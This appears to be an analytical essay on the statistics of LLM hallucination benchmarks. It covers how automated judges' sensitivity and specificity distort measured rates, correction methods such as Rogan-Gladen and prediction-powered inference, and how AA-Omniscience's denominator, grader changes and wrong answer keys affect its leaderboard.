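The 84% figure also excludes the 151 benign and questionable summaries. FaithJudge flagged 34 of the 84 benign ones and 38 of the 67 questionable ones, so it was inconsistent on the cases people found hard. When Tamber and colleagues counted both labels as hallucinations, balanced accuracy fell to 77.6%.

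### What a judge's errors do to a rate

FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 unwanted summaries, a sensitivity of 81%, and passed 176 of the 203 consistent ones, a specificity of 87%. Suppose a judge with these error rates reads 1,000 summaries, of which 50 contain hallucinations. It flags about 41 of the 50, and also about 126 of the 950 sound ones. The leaderboard would report 16.7% for a model whose true rate is 5%. In general,

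observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The judge would report a true hallucination rate of 10% as 20.1%, and it would shrink a real gap of five percentage points to 3.4. The shrinkage factor is sensitivity + specificity − 1, here 0.68, which is known as Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. With these figures, the judge overstates any true rate below about 42%, because there are enough sound summaries for its false alarms to outnumber the hallucinations it misses.

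Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen proposed in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

An observed 20.1% then becomes 10% again. The accuracy of this result depends on the accuracy of the two error rates. The estimate of FaithJudge's specificity comes from 203 summaries and has a Wilson interval of 81% to 91%, so false alarms alone could add 9 to 19 points to the measured hallucination rate of a model with no hallucinations.

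These figures don't apply to Vectara's leaderboard, because the FaithBench articles were hard by design and FaithJudge is a different judge from HHEM. A judge with 87% specificity would be expected to flag at least 13% of any model's summaries, but HHEM flagged only 0.7% of the leader's summaries on the old test. Its specificity on those summaries must have been about 99% or better. For ordinary news articles, the greater risk is therefore that HHEM misses hallucinations, which makes the published rates too low. The formula still applies, but using it would require measuring HHEM's sensitivity and specificity on a random sample of the leaderboard's own summaries.

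### Judges measured in 2026

Newer tests confirm that a judge's accuracy depends heavily on the task. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) had people label 3,224 answers to questions about supplied texts, some of them very long. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by then an old model, caught 82% of the hallucinations, but only 60% of its flags were correct. Because 35% of the answers contained hallucinations, these figures imply a specificity of about 71%. Every detector they compared by length did worse on texts longer than 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. This is a concern for Vectara's new test, where articles can run to about 24,000 words. People also found the task hard, and a single trained annotator was right about 77% of the time.

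More recent models do better. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had automatic judges rate from 1 to 5 how faithfully a text rendered a set of facts. On 108 texts held out from prompt tuning, Claude Opus 5 matched the human score exactly 70% of the time, and DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview 48%. These figures are not directly comparable with FaithJudge's yes-or-no accuracy, but the gap between them shows that the choice of judge still matters among 2026 models.

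Judging is much easier when the judge is given the right answer or only has to make a simple distinction. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash matched human labels on all 200 examples when it only had to tell a refusal from an invented answer. On two harder labeling tasks, agreement was 83% and 86%. In *HALP* (2026), GPT-4 matched the human consensus on 97% of 200 answers from models that interpret images. Human annotators also agree more when they have a verified answer to compare with. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement. Even with 200 matches out of 200, the disagreement rate could be as high as 1.9% by the Wilson interval, which is more than the gap between many neighboring models on a leaderboard.

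Some judges are unreliable even with a reference list. For *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked models for his own biography and gave five judges a list of known false statements to look for. GPT-4o-mini found 34% of them, and only a quarter of its flags were correct. Gemini 3 Pro found 88%, with 99% of its flags correct. The test covers only one person's life, so it is better evidence of how widely judges differ than of how accurate any judge is on other subjects.

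The human labels also contain errors. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, took summaries that annotators had called faithful as a whole and had five language models check them sentence by sentence. In one part of AggreFact, all five models flagged at least one sentence in 40% of these summaries. A reviewer checked a sample of 28 flagged sentences and confirmed that 22 were unsupported. People seem to accept a summary that is mostly right, although under the usual definition a single error makes it unfaithful. A judge that applies the definition strictly would then be marked wrong for some correct verdicts. FaithBench is less exposed to this problem because its annotators labeled individual passages, and the worst label determined each annotator's verdict on the summary.

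### A judge that errs more on one model

If a judge had the same error rates on every model, its hallucination rates would be wrong, but the ranking would usually be right. The ranking can be wrong when the judge's error rates depend on a model's style. Suppose model A has a true hallucination rate of 5% and model B has one of 10%. The judge catches 81% of hallucinations from both, but B writes plain sentences close to the source, which the judge is less likely to flag by mistake, so its specificity is 92% for B and 87% for A. A's observed rate is then 16.4% and B's is 15.3%, so B ranks ahead of A despite hallucinating twice as often. Testing more articles would make this ranking look more certain without correcting it.

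The Rogan-Gladen correction increases B's false lead from 1.4 percentage points to 2 if it uses the judge's error rates on A for both models. The corrected rates are then 5% for A and 3% for B.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which two judges reversed the ranking of two models on a test of biology questions with known true scores. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. A correction that assumed each judge had the same error rates for both models widened those gaps to 33 and 22 points, with intervals that excluded zero. The judges were in fact far worse at grading Gemma, with a J of 0.09 and 0.18, against 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen. They were grading exam answers as correct or incorrect, so the size of the effect may not carry over to summaries.

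Hallucination judging shows signs of the same problem. Tamber and colleagues note that FaithJudge flagged fewer summaries by Command-R, Mistral and Qwen than annotators had labeled unwanted. They also had three models apply the FaithJudge method to the same set of responses, 511 from each of three models.

| Model tested | Rate with o3-mini-high as judge | Rate with Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge | Rate with Llama 4 Maverick as judge |
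|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.2% | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| o3-mini-high | 12.5% | 5.7% | 18.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20.5% | 14.1% | 21.5% |

The hallucination rate for o3-mini-high is more than three times as high under the strictest judge as under the most lenient. Its rate differs from Gemini 2.0 Flash's by 4.5 points under one judge, but under another the order of the two models reverses by only two responses. Llama 4 Maverick ranks last under all three judges.

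Good overall agreement with people does not rule out this kind of error. Kochelka and colleagues tested whether models are less faithful to facts that contradict what they have learned. With their preferred judge, Kimi K3, the average score was 0.05 points lower on the five-point scale for altered facts than for true ones. With DeepSeek as the judge, the drop was 0.18 points on the same texts, although 81% of its scores had been within one point of the human scores in the main check. Kimi K3 also gave higher scores than the annotators did, by 0.35 points for true facts and 0.16 for altered ones. The 0.19-point gap between those two figures is about four times the drop measured with Kimi K3.

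### Counting rank reversals

Ten models form 45 pairs. Tamber and colleagues counted how many of these pairs each automatic ranking put in the opposite order from FaithBench's annotators, with all three kinds of hallucination included. Vectara's leaderboard, which uses HHEM, reversed 16 pairs, and FaithJudge reversed six. A random ranking would reverse 22.5 pairs on average, and 16 or fewer about one time in seven, so by this measure the leaderboard's agreement with the annotators is barely distinguishable from chance.

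The count of 16 is doubtful. Bao and colleagues print the leaderboard's ranking beside the human rates for the same ten models, and their table contains only five reversals when all three labels count as hallucinations. A random order would produce so few reversals less than one time in a thousand. They conclude that the two rankings generally align. Tamber and colleagues combined the annotators' labels differently and may have used a later edition of the leaderboard, but they do not explain the difference between the two counts.

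The human ranking is also too imprecise to be a firm standard. With 75 articles per model, a rate of 68% has a standard error of 5.4 percentage points. Llama 3.1 70B is one summary behind GPT-4o and one ahead of Gemini 1.5 Flash. The five reversals in Bao and colleagues' table involve differences of one to six summaries. Only the largest, between Command-R and Mistral 7B, could be statistically significant, and only if Command-R also failed on every article on which Mistral failed. Command-R ranked last for unwanted hallucinations in the first version of *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), but rose to eighth in the final version, which has a few more articles.

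The rankings also depend on which labels are counted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ties for third when only unwanted hallucinations count, but ranks seventh when benign ones are included, because it often added true information that was not in the article.

The comparison between HHEM and FaithJudge is also uneven. FaithJudge ranked the models on the same summaries the annotators had labeled, guided by human notes on the other summaries. The leaderboard ranked them on about 1,000 articles, most of them easier. A model might do well on ordinary articles and badly on hard ones, which would count as a reversal even if HHEM made no mistakes. A fairer test would rank the models by HHEM's verdicts on the same 75 articles. The accuracy figures are stronger evidence of HHEM's weakness than the reversals are.

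### Correcting a judged rate with human labels

A leaderboard can keep its automatic judge and have people label a small sample of the same summaries. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the sample to estimate sensitivity and specificity, then apply the Rogan-Gladen correction. The standard error of the corrected rate *r* is approximately

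√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *r*)² × *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + *r*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

Here *p* is the observed rate on *n* judged summaries, *s* is sensitivity, *c* is specificity, and people have labeled *m*₀ sound summaries and *m*₁ hallucinated ones. The last two terms under the root represent uncertainty about the judge, and judging more summaries does not reduce them. Dividing by a J below 1 widens the interval further. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected ones almost never did.

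Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name, corrects the average directly:

corrected rate = judge's rate on the large set − (judge's rate − human rate) on the labeled sample

If the judge flags 16.7% of the labeled sample and people find hallucinations in 5%, the method subtracts 11.7 points from the judge's rate on the large set. *PPI++* (2023) refines this by choosing how much weight to give the judge, and its estimate is essentially never less precise than one from the human labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the judge is biased.

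To compare the methods, suppose that 7,731 summaries have a true hallucination rate of 5%, that a judge with FaithJudge's error rates scores all of them, and that people label a random 600. The table gives the average result each method would produce.

| Method | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 16.7% | ±0.8 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 5% | ±4.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 5% | ±2.9 points |
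| PPI++ | 5% | ±1.6 points |
| The 600 human labels alone | 5% | ±1.7 points |

The judge alone gives the narrowest interval, but its estimate is wrong. Of the two basic corrections, prediction-powered inference gives the narrower interval. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that it has the smaller variance. Surprisingly, the judge's verdicts on over 7,000 further summaries add almost nothing to the 600 human ones. When hallucinations are rare, most of this judge's flags are false alarms, so they do little to identify the summaries that contain hallucinations. Lee and colleagues derive a condition which implies that, at a true rate of 5%, sensitivity and specificity must both be about 96% before the Rogan-Gladen correction beats using the same number of human labels alone. If both were 98%, PPI++ would narrow the interval to ±1.1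 points, so a better judge would make the method worthwhile.

The labeled sample also has to resemble the summaries being scored. Prediction-powered inference requires a random sample of those summaries. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction works even if the share of hallucinations differs between the two sets, but only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. FaithBench's labels probably fail even that condition for the rest of the leaderboard, since its selection favored summaries that detectors have trouble classifying. Because a judge's errors can differ by model, each model also needs its own sample. Vectara's old leaderboard covered more than 130 models, so 600 labels for each would have required at least 78,000 human verdicts.

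## AA-Omniscience: a different denominator, new questions and a new grader

In AA-Omniscience, the factual test from Artificial Analysis, a model answers short questions from memory, without documents, web search or other tools. A grading model then compares each reply with an answer key, which avoids much of the difficulty that FaithBench's annotators had with summaries. The test's hallucination rate is easy to misread because its denominator is the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly, not all its answers.

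*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then reworded or dropped the ambiguous ones. The prompt tells the model being tested to reply with just the answer, and that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong.

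The grader gives each reply one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, and the key says 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partial, incorrect and abstaining replies, the three published scores are

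accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

Each score has a different leader. The table gives the top three from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version in use in late 2026, which has 3,000 questions. The words in parentheses are settings for how much the model reasons before it answers.

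| Score | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon (high), 54 | Claude Opus 5.5 (max), 48 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 (xhigh), 67% | Claude Opus 5.5 (xhigh), 66% |
| Hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon (high), 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon (high), 11% | Command A+, 14% |

Any two of accuracy, net score and hallucination rate determine the third. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 46, so it answered 22% incorrectly. It missed 32%, so its hallucination rate is 22 out of 32, or about 69%. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy is about 59%. Out of 3,000 questions, Fable gave about 2,040 correct answers and 660 incorrect ones, and Carbon gave about 1,760 correct answers and 140 incorrect ones. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate but isn't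 in the top three by net score, so it answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

Whether Carbon or Fable is better depends on how much harm a false answer does. The net score subtracts a full point for each false answer, so guessing is worthwhile only when the model is more than 50% sure. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could subtract half a point. Fable would then score about 57 and Carbon about 56, eliminating Carbon's eight-point lead.

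### What the denominator does

When AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, had the lowest hallucination rate of any model tested. The next table compares its rate with two other ways of counting the same false answers. The two middle columns, which leave out partial answers, are calculated from the accuracy and hallucination rates in Jackson and colleagues' paper and, for Claude 4.1 Opus, in Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025).

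| Model | Accuracy | False answers, as a share of all questions | False answers, as a share of correct and false answers | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 58% | 26% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 46% | 48% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 50% | 64% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 56% | 81% |

Haiku's hallucination rate of 26% was less than a third of GPT-5's, but 58% of the answers Haiku gave were false, a slightly higher share than GPT-5's. The 26% therefore doesn't mean that about three in four of Haiku's answers were true. Haiku did well on the published measure because it declined most of the questions it couldn't answer. Declining is valuable in a system that can pass the question to a search engine or a person.

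The denominator also shrinks as a model learns more. Suppose a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right and 200 wrong, and declines the other 300. Its hallucination rate is 200 out of 500, or 40%. Its successor correctly answers 100 of the questions the old model declined and responds to the rest in the same way. The successor still gives 200 wrong answers, but its hallucination rate is 200 out of 400, or 50%. Conversely, if the first model had declined 100 of the questions it got right, its rate would have fallen to 33%.

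A model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of zero. Its net score is also zero, which would have put it fourth out of 36 models at launch. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of the net score but note that no model came close to declining everything, as the lowest attempt rate was 42%.

One model had come close by September 2026, when Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. The next model was at 12%. MiniCPM5-1B therefore declined or gave a partial answer on 99% of the questions it did not answer correctly. Models of about that size answered very few questions correctly. In the March 2026 edition of the page, Llama 3.2 1B got 6.9% right and Gemma 3 1B got 3.6%. If MiniCPM5-1B did no better, it declined or only partly answered more than nine-tenths of the test.

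The March edition also listed two older Anthropic models, Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude 4 Opus, with a hallucination rate of 0%. This was probably a display error, because neither model appears in the page's accuracy data and the launch announcement had put Claude 4.1 Opus at 48%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, listed third at 25%, most likely had the lowest rate among the models with data.

Abstention also earns credit in the company's overall ranking, the Intelligence Index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10% in that index and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. A model that declined all 3,000 questions would score 5 of these 15 points. Fable scores about 8.4 and Carbon about 10.3.

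### Error bars when every model has its own denominator

AA-Omniscience calculates a model's hallucination rate only from the questions the model missed, so the sample is smaller than the full test. Fable missed 32% of the 3,000 questions, or 960. At a hallucination rate of 69%, the standard error is √(0.69 × 0.31 / 960), or 1.5 percentage points, and the 95% interval is about ±3 points. If the same rate were calculated from all 3,000 questions, the interval would be ±1.7 points.

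More knowledgeable models therefore have less precise rates. Carbon missed about 1,240 questions, and its 11% rate has an interval of ±1.7 points. A future model with 90% accuracy would miss only 300 questions, so a rate of 70% would have an interval of more than ±5 points. Rates for a single domain are even less precise. If the six domains were equal in size, each would have 500 questions. Fable would miss about 160 of them, and its rate would have an interval of ±7 points.

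Many of the differences are much larger than this. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% at maximum effort, against 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra missed at least 2,000 of the 6,000 questions on the older test used here, so its interval was at most about ±2 points. Its accuracy was also four points higher than Sol's, so the number of false answers fell by slightly more than the two rates imply. Smaller gaps need more care. Command A+, at 14%, is three points behind Carbon. The unrounded gap could be anywhere from two to four points, which is roughly 1.6 to 3 times the standard error of the difference.

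A paired comparison works for accuracy and for the net score, because every model faces the same questions and each question adds a fixed number of points. It doesn't work directly for the hallucination rate, since a question that Carbon missed and Fable answered correctly is in Carbon's denominator but not in Fable's. Here is an invented example with 3,000 questions:

| | Questions | A's false answers | B's false answers |
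|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by both models | 750 | 470 | 500 |
| Missed by A only | 450 | 250 | – |
| Missed by B only | 150 | – | 85 |
| Hallucination rate | | 720 of 1,200 (60%) | 585 of 900 (65%) |

One option is to compare the models only on the 750 questions that both missed, where the gap is four points. This is a proper paired comparison, but it discards 600 questions and keeps the hardest ones. It also measures something different from what the leaderboard measures.

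The bootstrap, which the statistician Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, keeps all the data. It treats the questions in the test as a stand-in for the unlimited supply from which they came:

1. Draw 3,000 questions at random from the 3,000 in the test, putting each one back after drawing it. Some questions come up twice or more, and about 37% don't come up at all.
2. Look up the grades that both models received on the drawn questions, and recalculate both hallucination rates, each with its own new denominator.
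3. Record the difference between the two rates.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The range that holds the middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

No model has to answer anything again, so the procedure takes seconds on a laptop. Both models are rescored on the same draw, so a batch of unusually tempting questions raises both rates together, and much of the effect cancels out of the gap between them. Suppose that in the example both models gave false answers to 380 of the questions they both missed. The standard error of the five-point gap is then about 1.8 points, compared with 2.1 if the two rates came from separate tests. The 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 8.6 points instead of 0.8 to 9.2. The gain in precision is smaller than pairing usually brings because only the shared misses contribute to it.

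Like the formula it replaces, the bootstrap cannot detect errors by the grader or in the answer key, because every draw contains the same errors. If the question-writing agent took several questions from one document, the interval will also be too narrow unless the bootstrap draws whole documents instead of single questions. An outsider can't run it on the full test, because it requires every model's grade on every question and most of the questions are private. Artificial Analysis could publish the results without revealing any questions.

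### Ten repetitions and a standard deviation of 0.005

Artificial Analysis runs the test once per model. To justify this, Jackson and colleagues report that they ran a sample of models ten times each and that the standard deviation of every model's net score was below 0.005. They don't state the scale. The published score runs from −100 to 100, and on 6,000 questions any change of grade that affects the score moves it by at least 0.017. A standard deviation below 0.005 on that scale would mean that a model's ten runs had almost identical net scores, which is hard to believe because models choose their words partly by chance. The figure probably refers to the score before multiplication by 100, in which case it is equivalent to 0.5 points on the published scale.

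Either way, the figure leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. Claude 4.1 Opus led at launch with a net score of 4.8, from about 36% correct answers and 31% incorrect ones. Each question contributes +1, 0 or −1, so the standard error is

100 × √((0.36 + 0.31 − 0.048²) / 6,000) ≈ 1.1 points

The 95% interval is therefore about 2.7 to 6.9, which supports the announcement's claim that the model gave more correct answers than incorrect ones. The interval is also more than twice as wide as one based on a standard deviation of 0.5.

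A single run was still a sensible choice, because the money for repeat runs would be better spent on more questions. If the variation between runs has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, it accounts for less than a quarter of the variance in a one-run score, and the rest comes from the choice of questions. Running the test a hundred times would reduce the standard error only from about 1.1 to 0.9 points.

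More questions would also make the results by domain more reliable. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Jackson and colleagues conclude that users should choose a model by domain. But with around 1,000 questions per domain, a net score has a standard error of about 2.6 points, and the unpaired difference between two models has a standard error of about 3.7 points, so some of these leads could be due to chance. Grok 4 Fast is a better candidate for a real specialty because it ranked seventh in science but sixteenth overall, though a large jump somewhere is to be expected when comparing 36 models across six domains.

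### New questions in version 1.1

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set, reducing it from 6,000 questions to 3,000. It removed questions that had become too easy, withdrew the 600 it had published with the first version, corrected questions that were ambiguous or had errors, and added new ones. The company says that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, and that most models have a lower net score on the new one because the easy questions are gone. Sebastian Raschka, who maintains a gallery of language models, treats scores for the Intelligence Index as a whole the same way. In *aa intelligence index*, he stores old and new scores in separate fields and records a model that has no new score as "N/A", even if it had an old one.

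Removing easy questions should make it easier to separate the leading models, since a question that every model gets right doesn't help compare them. But halving the test makes this harder by widening the intervals. On the old version, where Fable missed about 1,980 questions, its hallucination rate had an interval of ±2 points. The interval is now ±3 points.

Artificial Analysis charts each model's net score on both versions, but not its hallucination rate. The rounded scores on the two pages are enough to estimate that rate for Fable at maximum effort.

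| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | Version 1, September 2026 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67% | 68% |
| Net score | 43 | 46 |
| Implied hallucination rate | 73% | 69% |
| Range allowing for rounding | 69–77% | 65–73% |

Fable's net score rose, although most models' scores fell. The corrected keys may have given it credit for answers that were already right, or the new questions may have suited it. The rise could also be due to chance, since three points is within two standard errors. Because the two scores are rounded to whole numbers, the change in its hallucination rate could be anything from a rise of four points to a fall of twelve, and reporting the scores to one decimal place would have been enough to tell which way it moved.

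The order near the top is just as unstable. In September GPT-6 Astra (high) led the old version by net score, with 44 to Fable's 43. On 6,000 questions each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so this lead was weak evidence that Astra was better. On the new version Fable is in the top three but Astra isn't. Carbon's eight-point lead over Fable is about four times its unpaired standard error, which makes it much more secure than Astra's earlier lead or Claude Opus 5.5's two-point lead over Fable.

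The company also compared models' net scores on the new version's public and private questions. Across 86 models, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991, and the public scores were on average 0.2 points lower. A correlation this high suggests that both sets rank the models in broadly the same order, but it depends on how widely the scores are spread. If the net scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, an individual model's public and private scores would still typically differ by about 3.3 points, more than the gap between second and third place.

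It also results partly from how such sets are made. For the first version, Jackson and colleagues sampled the public questions so that models' results on them would closely match those on the full set. They warn that the public set is too small for conclusions about single domains. A comparison made at launch also can't show whether developers have trained on the public questions, because those questions had only just come out. The comparison will be more informative in a year. If some models then do much better on the public set than on the private one, they were probably trained on the public questions.

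The choice of which questions to remove can also affect the ranking. Removing questions that today's strong models answer correctly takes away points those models had earned, while a model that wasn't used in the selection may still answer some of the remaining questions correctly. Artificial Analysis warns of a similar problem with Humanity's Last Exam, whose creators picked questions that certain models got wrong. It discourages comparing those models directly with others.

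### Three graders in a year

The grader has changed twice since launch, both times before the new questions arrived.

| Period | Questions | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, November 2025 | 6,000 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview |
| From the first half of 2026 | 6,000 | Gemini 3 Flash Preview |
| From August 2026 | 6,000 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| From October 2026 | 3,000 (version 1.1) | GPT-5.6 Luna |

The first change was necessary because Google had withdrawn the original grader. Jackson and colleagues had picked that grader over three others because it agreed best with human grading. The second change was an upgrade. Artificial Analysis (2026) said the effect was small, with most models moving by less than a point on the Intelligence Index and one by 2.7 points.

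That doesn't establish that hallucination rates barely moved. The announcement covered new graders for three tests and an update to a fourth, and the index combines their effects. The hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience had a weight of 4% in the index at that time, so a model's rate could have changed by 20 percentage points and moved the index by only 0.8 points. Changes that large are unlikely, but the index can't rule them out.

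Some scores had already shifted between November 2025 and March 2026 on what was nominally the same test. Grok 4's accuracy rose from 39% to 41.4%, and GPT-5's, at high effort, rose from 39% to 40.7%. These increases are larger than expected from repeated runs if the run-to-run standard deviation is 0.5 points. Possible causes include the new grader, a changed model and corrected questions. The effect on Grok 4's hallucination rate of 64% would depend on how the extra correct answers had been marked before. If the old grader had marked them incorrect, the rate would fall to about 62.5%. If it had marked them partial, the rate would rise to about 66.6%, because the denominator would shrink while the numerator stayed the same.

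Borderline grades are common enough to matter, and the launch prompt for the grader handles some of them inconsistently. An answer of "100.2 million" is correct when the key is "100 million," but "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the key is 28 million. The prompt requires numbers to match to the last significant figure, yet it accepts 1.75 for a height of 1.73 meters. An answer of "1.5" for NumPy version 1.5.0 is graded incorrect, although the prompt describes it as correct but incomplete. A reply that claims not to know but names two candidates, one of them right, counts as not attempted. Different graders may resolve these contradictions differently. For a model with 960 missed questions, moving 30 answers from incorrect to partially correct lowers the hallucination rate by three percentage points, as much as the sampling margin.

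Correcting the rates for the grader's mistakes would require human labels, as it does for summaries, and the labels would have to cover all four grades. Confusing a partial answer with a false one affects the hallucination rate but not accuracy, while confusing it with a correct one affects both.

### Reasoning effort

Each leaderboard row is a model at a particular setting, and the setting can matter as much as the model. The March 2026 page gives exact accuracies for GPT-5 at four levels of reasoning effort.

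| GPT-5 setting | Correct, of 6,000 | Accuracy | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2,439 | 40.7% | 3,561 |
| Medium | 2,332 | 38.9% | 3,668 |
| Low | 2,246 | 37.4% | 3,754 |
| Minimal | 1,684 | 28.1% | 4,316 |

Most of the gain comes from going from minimal to low effort, which adds 562 correct answers. Going from low to high adds 193. The 1.8-point gap between medium and high is twice its unpaired standard error. A paired comparison would probably make the gap clearer, because one model at two settings should get mostly the same questions right. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview shows a larger difference, with 55.9% at high effort and 47.1% at low.

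Reasoning can help even with questions of pure recall, because a model can use the extra steps to work out which of several half-remembered answers fits the question, or to rule out a date that can't be right. The same steps can also lead it to guess. More effort can therefore raise or lower the hallucination rate. The rate falls if the model abstains instead of giving a false answer, and rises if it does the reverse. It also rises if a correct answer replaces an abstention, because the denominator shrinks.

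More effort doesn't always raise the net score. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 44 at high effort and 43 at the next level up, xhigh, and its maximum setting did no better than that. One point is well within sampling error, so the extra effort brought no visible benefit on this test. On the new version, Fable's accuracy is 68% at maximum effort and 67% at xhigh, a gap about as large as that between neighboring rows on many leaderboards.

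A headline such as "Astra's hallucination rate is 51%" should include the effort setting, because a buyer who runs the model at low effort to save money needs the rate at low effort. Some rows may also combine two models. The entries for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 are labeled "Default Fallback," and an earlier entry for Claude Fable 5 lists Opus 4.8 as its fallback, which suggests that a second model takes over when the first doesn't reply.

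### When the answer key is wrong

The best-documented error rate for an answer key comes from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, by Wei, Karina and colleagues, describes the test and the scoring idea on which Jackson and colleagues based their net score. A question was included only if two people independently gave the same answer. A third person then answered a random 1,000 of the questions and disagreed with the key on 5.6% of them. About half of these disagreements were mistakes by the third person or the grader. The other half, 2.8% of the sample, came from real faults such as ambiguous questions or websites that contradict each other. The Wilson interval for the 2.8% figure is 1.9% to 4.0%.

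An error rate of 3% sounds harmless, and it is for accuracy as long as models score around 40%. It lowers a score of 40% by about one point. It matters far more for low hallucination rates. A model that gives the true answer to a question with a wrong key receives the grade "incorrect," which is how the test records a hallucination. If *e* is the share of wrong keys, and *c* and *i* are now the shares of all questions that the model truly gets right and wrong, the measured hallucination rate is

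(*i* + *e* × *c*) / (1 − *c* + *e* × *c*)

provided that the faults are spread evenly and no model happens to match a wrong key. The table applies this with 3% of keys wrong.

| Model's true performance | True hallucination rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% right, 28% wrong, 12% declined | 70% | 71.3% |
| 60% right, 5% wrong, 35% declined | 12.5% | 16.3% |
| 60% right, none wrong, 40% declined | 0% | 4.3% |
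| 30% right, none wrong, 70% declined | 0% | 1.3% |

The first model's rate hardly changes. The last two models never state a falsehood, but their measured hallucination rates are 4.3% and 1.3%. The more knowledgeable one ranks lower because it gave more true answers, and so more of them contradicted the answer key. Gemini 4 Argon's published rate of 4% is low enough that errors in the key could account for much of it.

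Wrong answer keys can also reverse a ranking by accuracy. Suppose the key repeats a popular mistake, such as a wrong birth date that many websites have copied. A model that gives the wrong date then gets the point instead of one that gives the true date. If this happened on every faulty question in a test with 3% wrong keys, the more accurate model would appear three points behind on those questions when it should be three points ahead, a swing of six points. The real effect is surely smaller, since many faulty questions are merely ambiguous and neither model can answer some of the others.

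Removing easy questions raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys unless someone also repairs the keys. Models from different developers are unlikely to all match a wrong key, so questions that nearly every model gets right have few wrong keys. Suppose that 120 of 6,000 questions, or 2%, have wrong keys, and that the testers remove 3,000 easy questions whose keys are correct. The 120 faulty questions are then 4% of what remains. Artificial Analysis therefore needed to correct faulty questions for version 1.1, and it did, but how far anyone can trust a rate as low as 4% depends on how many faults are left.

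Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google repaired SimpleQA in a similar way in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025). They cut the test to 1,000 questions, removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics, reconciled conflicting sources and revised the grader's instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on the new set with an F1 score of 55.6, ahead of GPT-5. F1 here combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones. The repaired test should be more accurate question by question, but it is less precise because it has fewer than a quarter of the original questions. An accuracy of 55% has an interval of ±3 points on 1,000 questions, compared with ±1.5 on 4,326.

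The two versions of SimpleQA differ in topics, difficulty and grader instructions as well as in their answer keys, so comparing a model's scores on them doesn't show how much the errors in the old key mattered. A cleaner test would take models' existing answers to the retained questions and have the same grader mark them twice, once against the old key and once against the new one. Any change in rank would then be due to the key.

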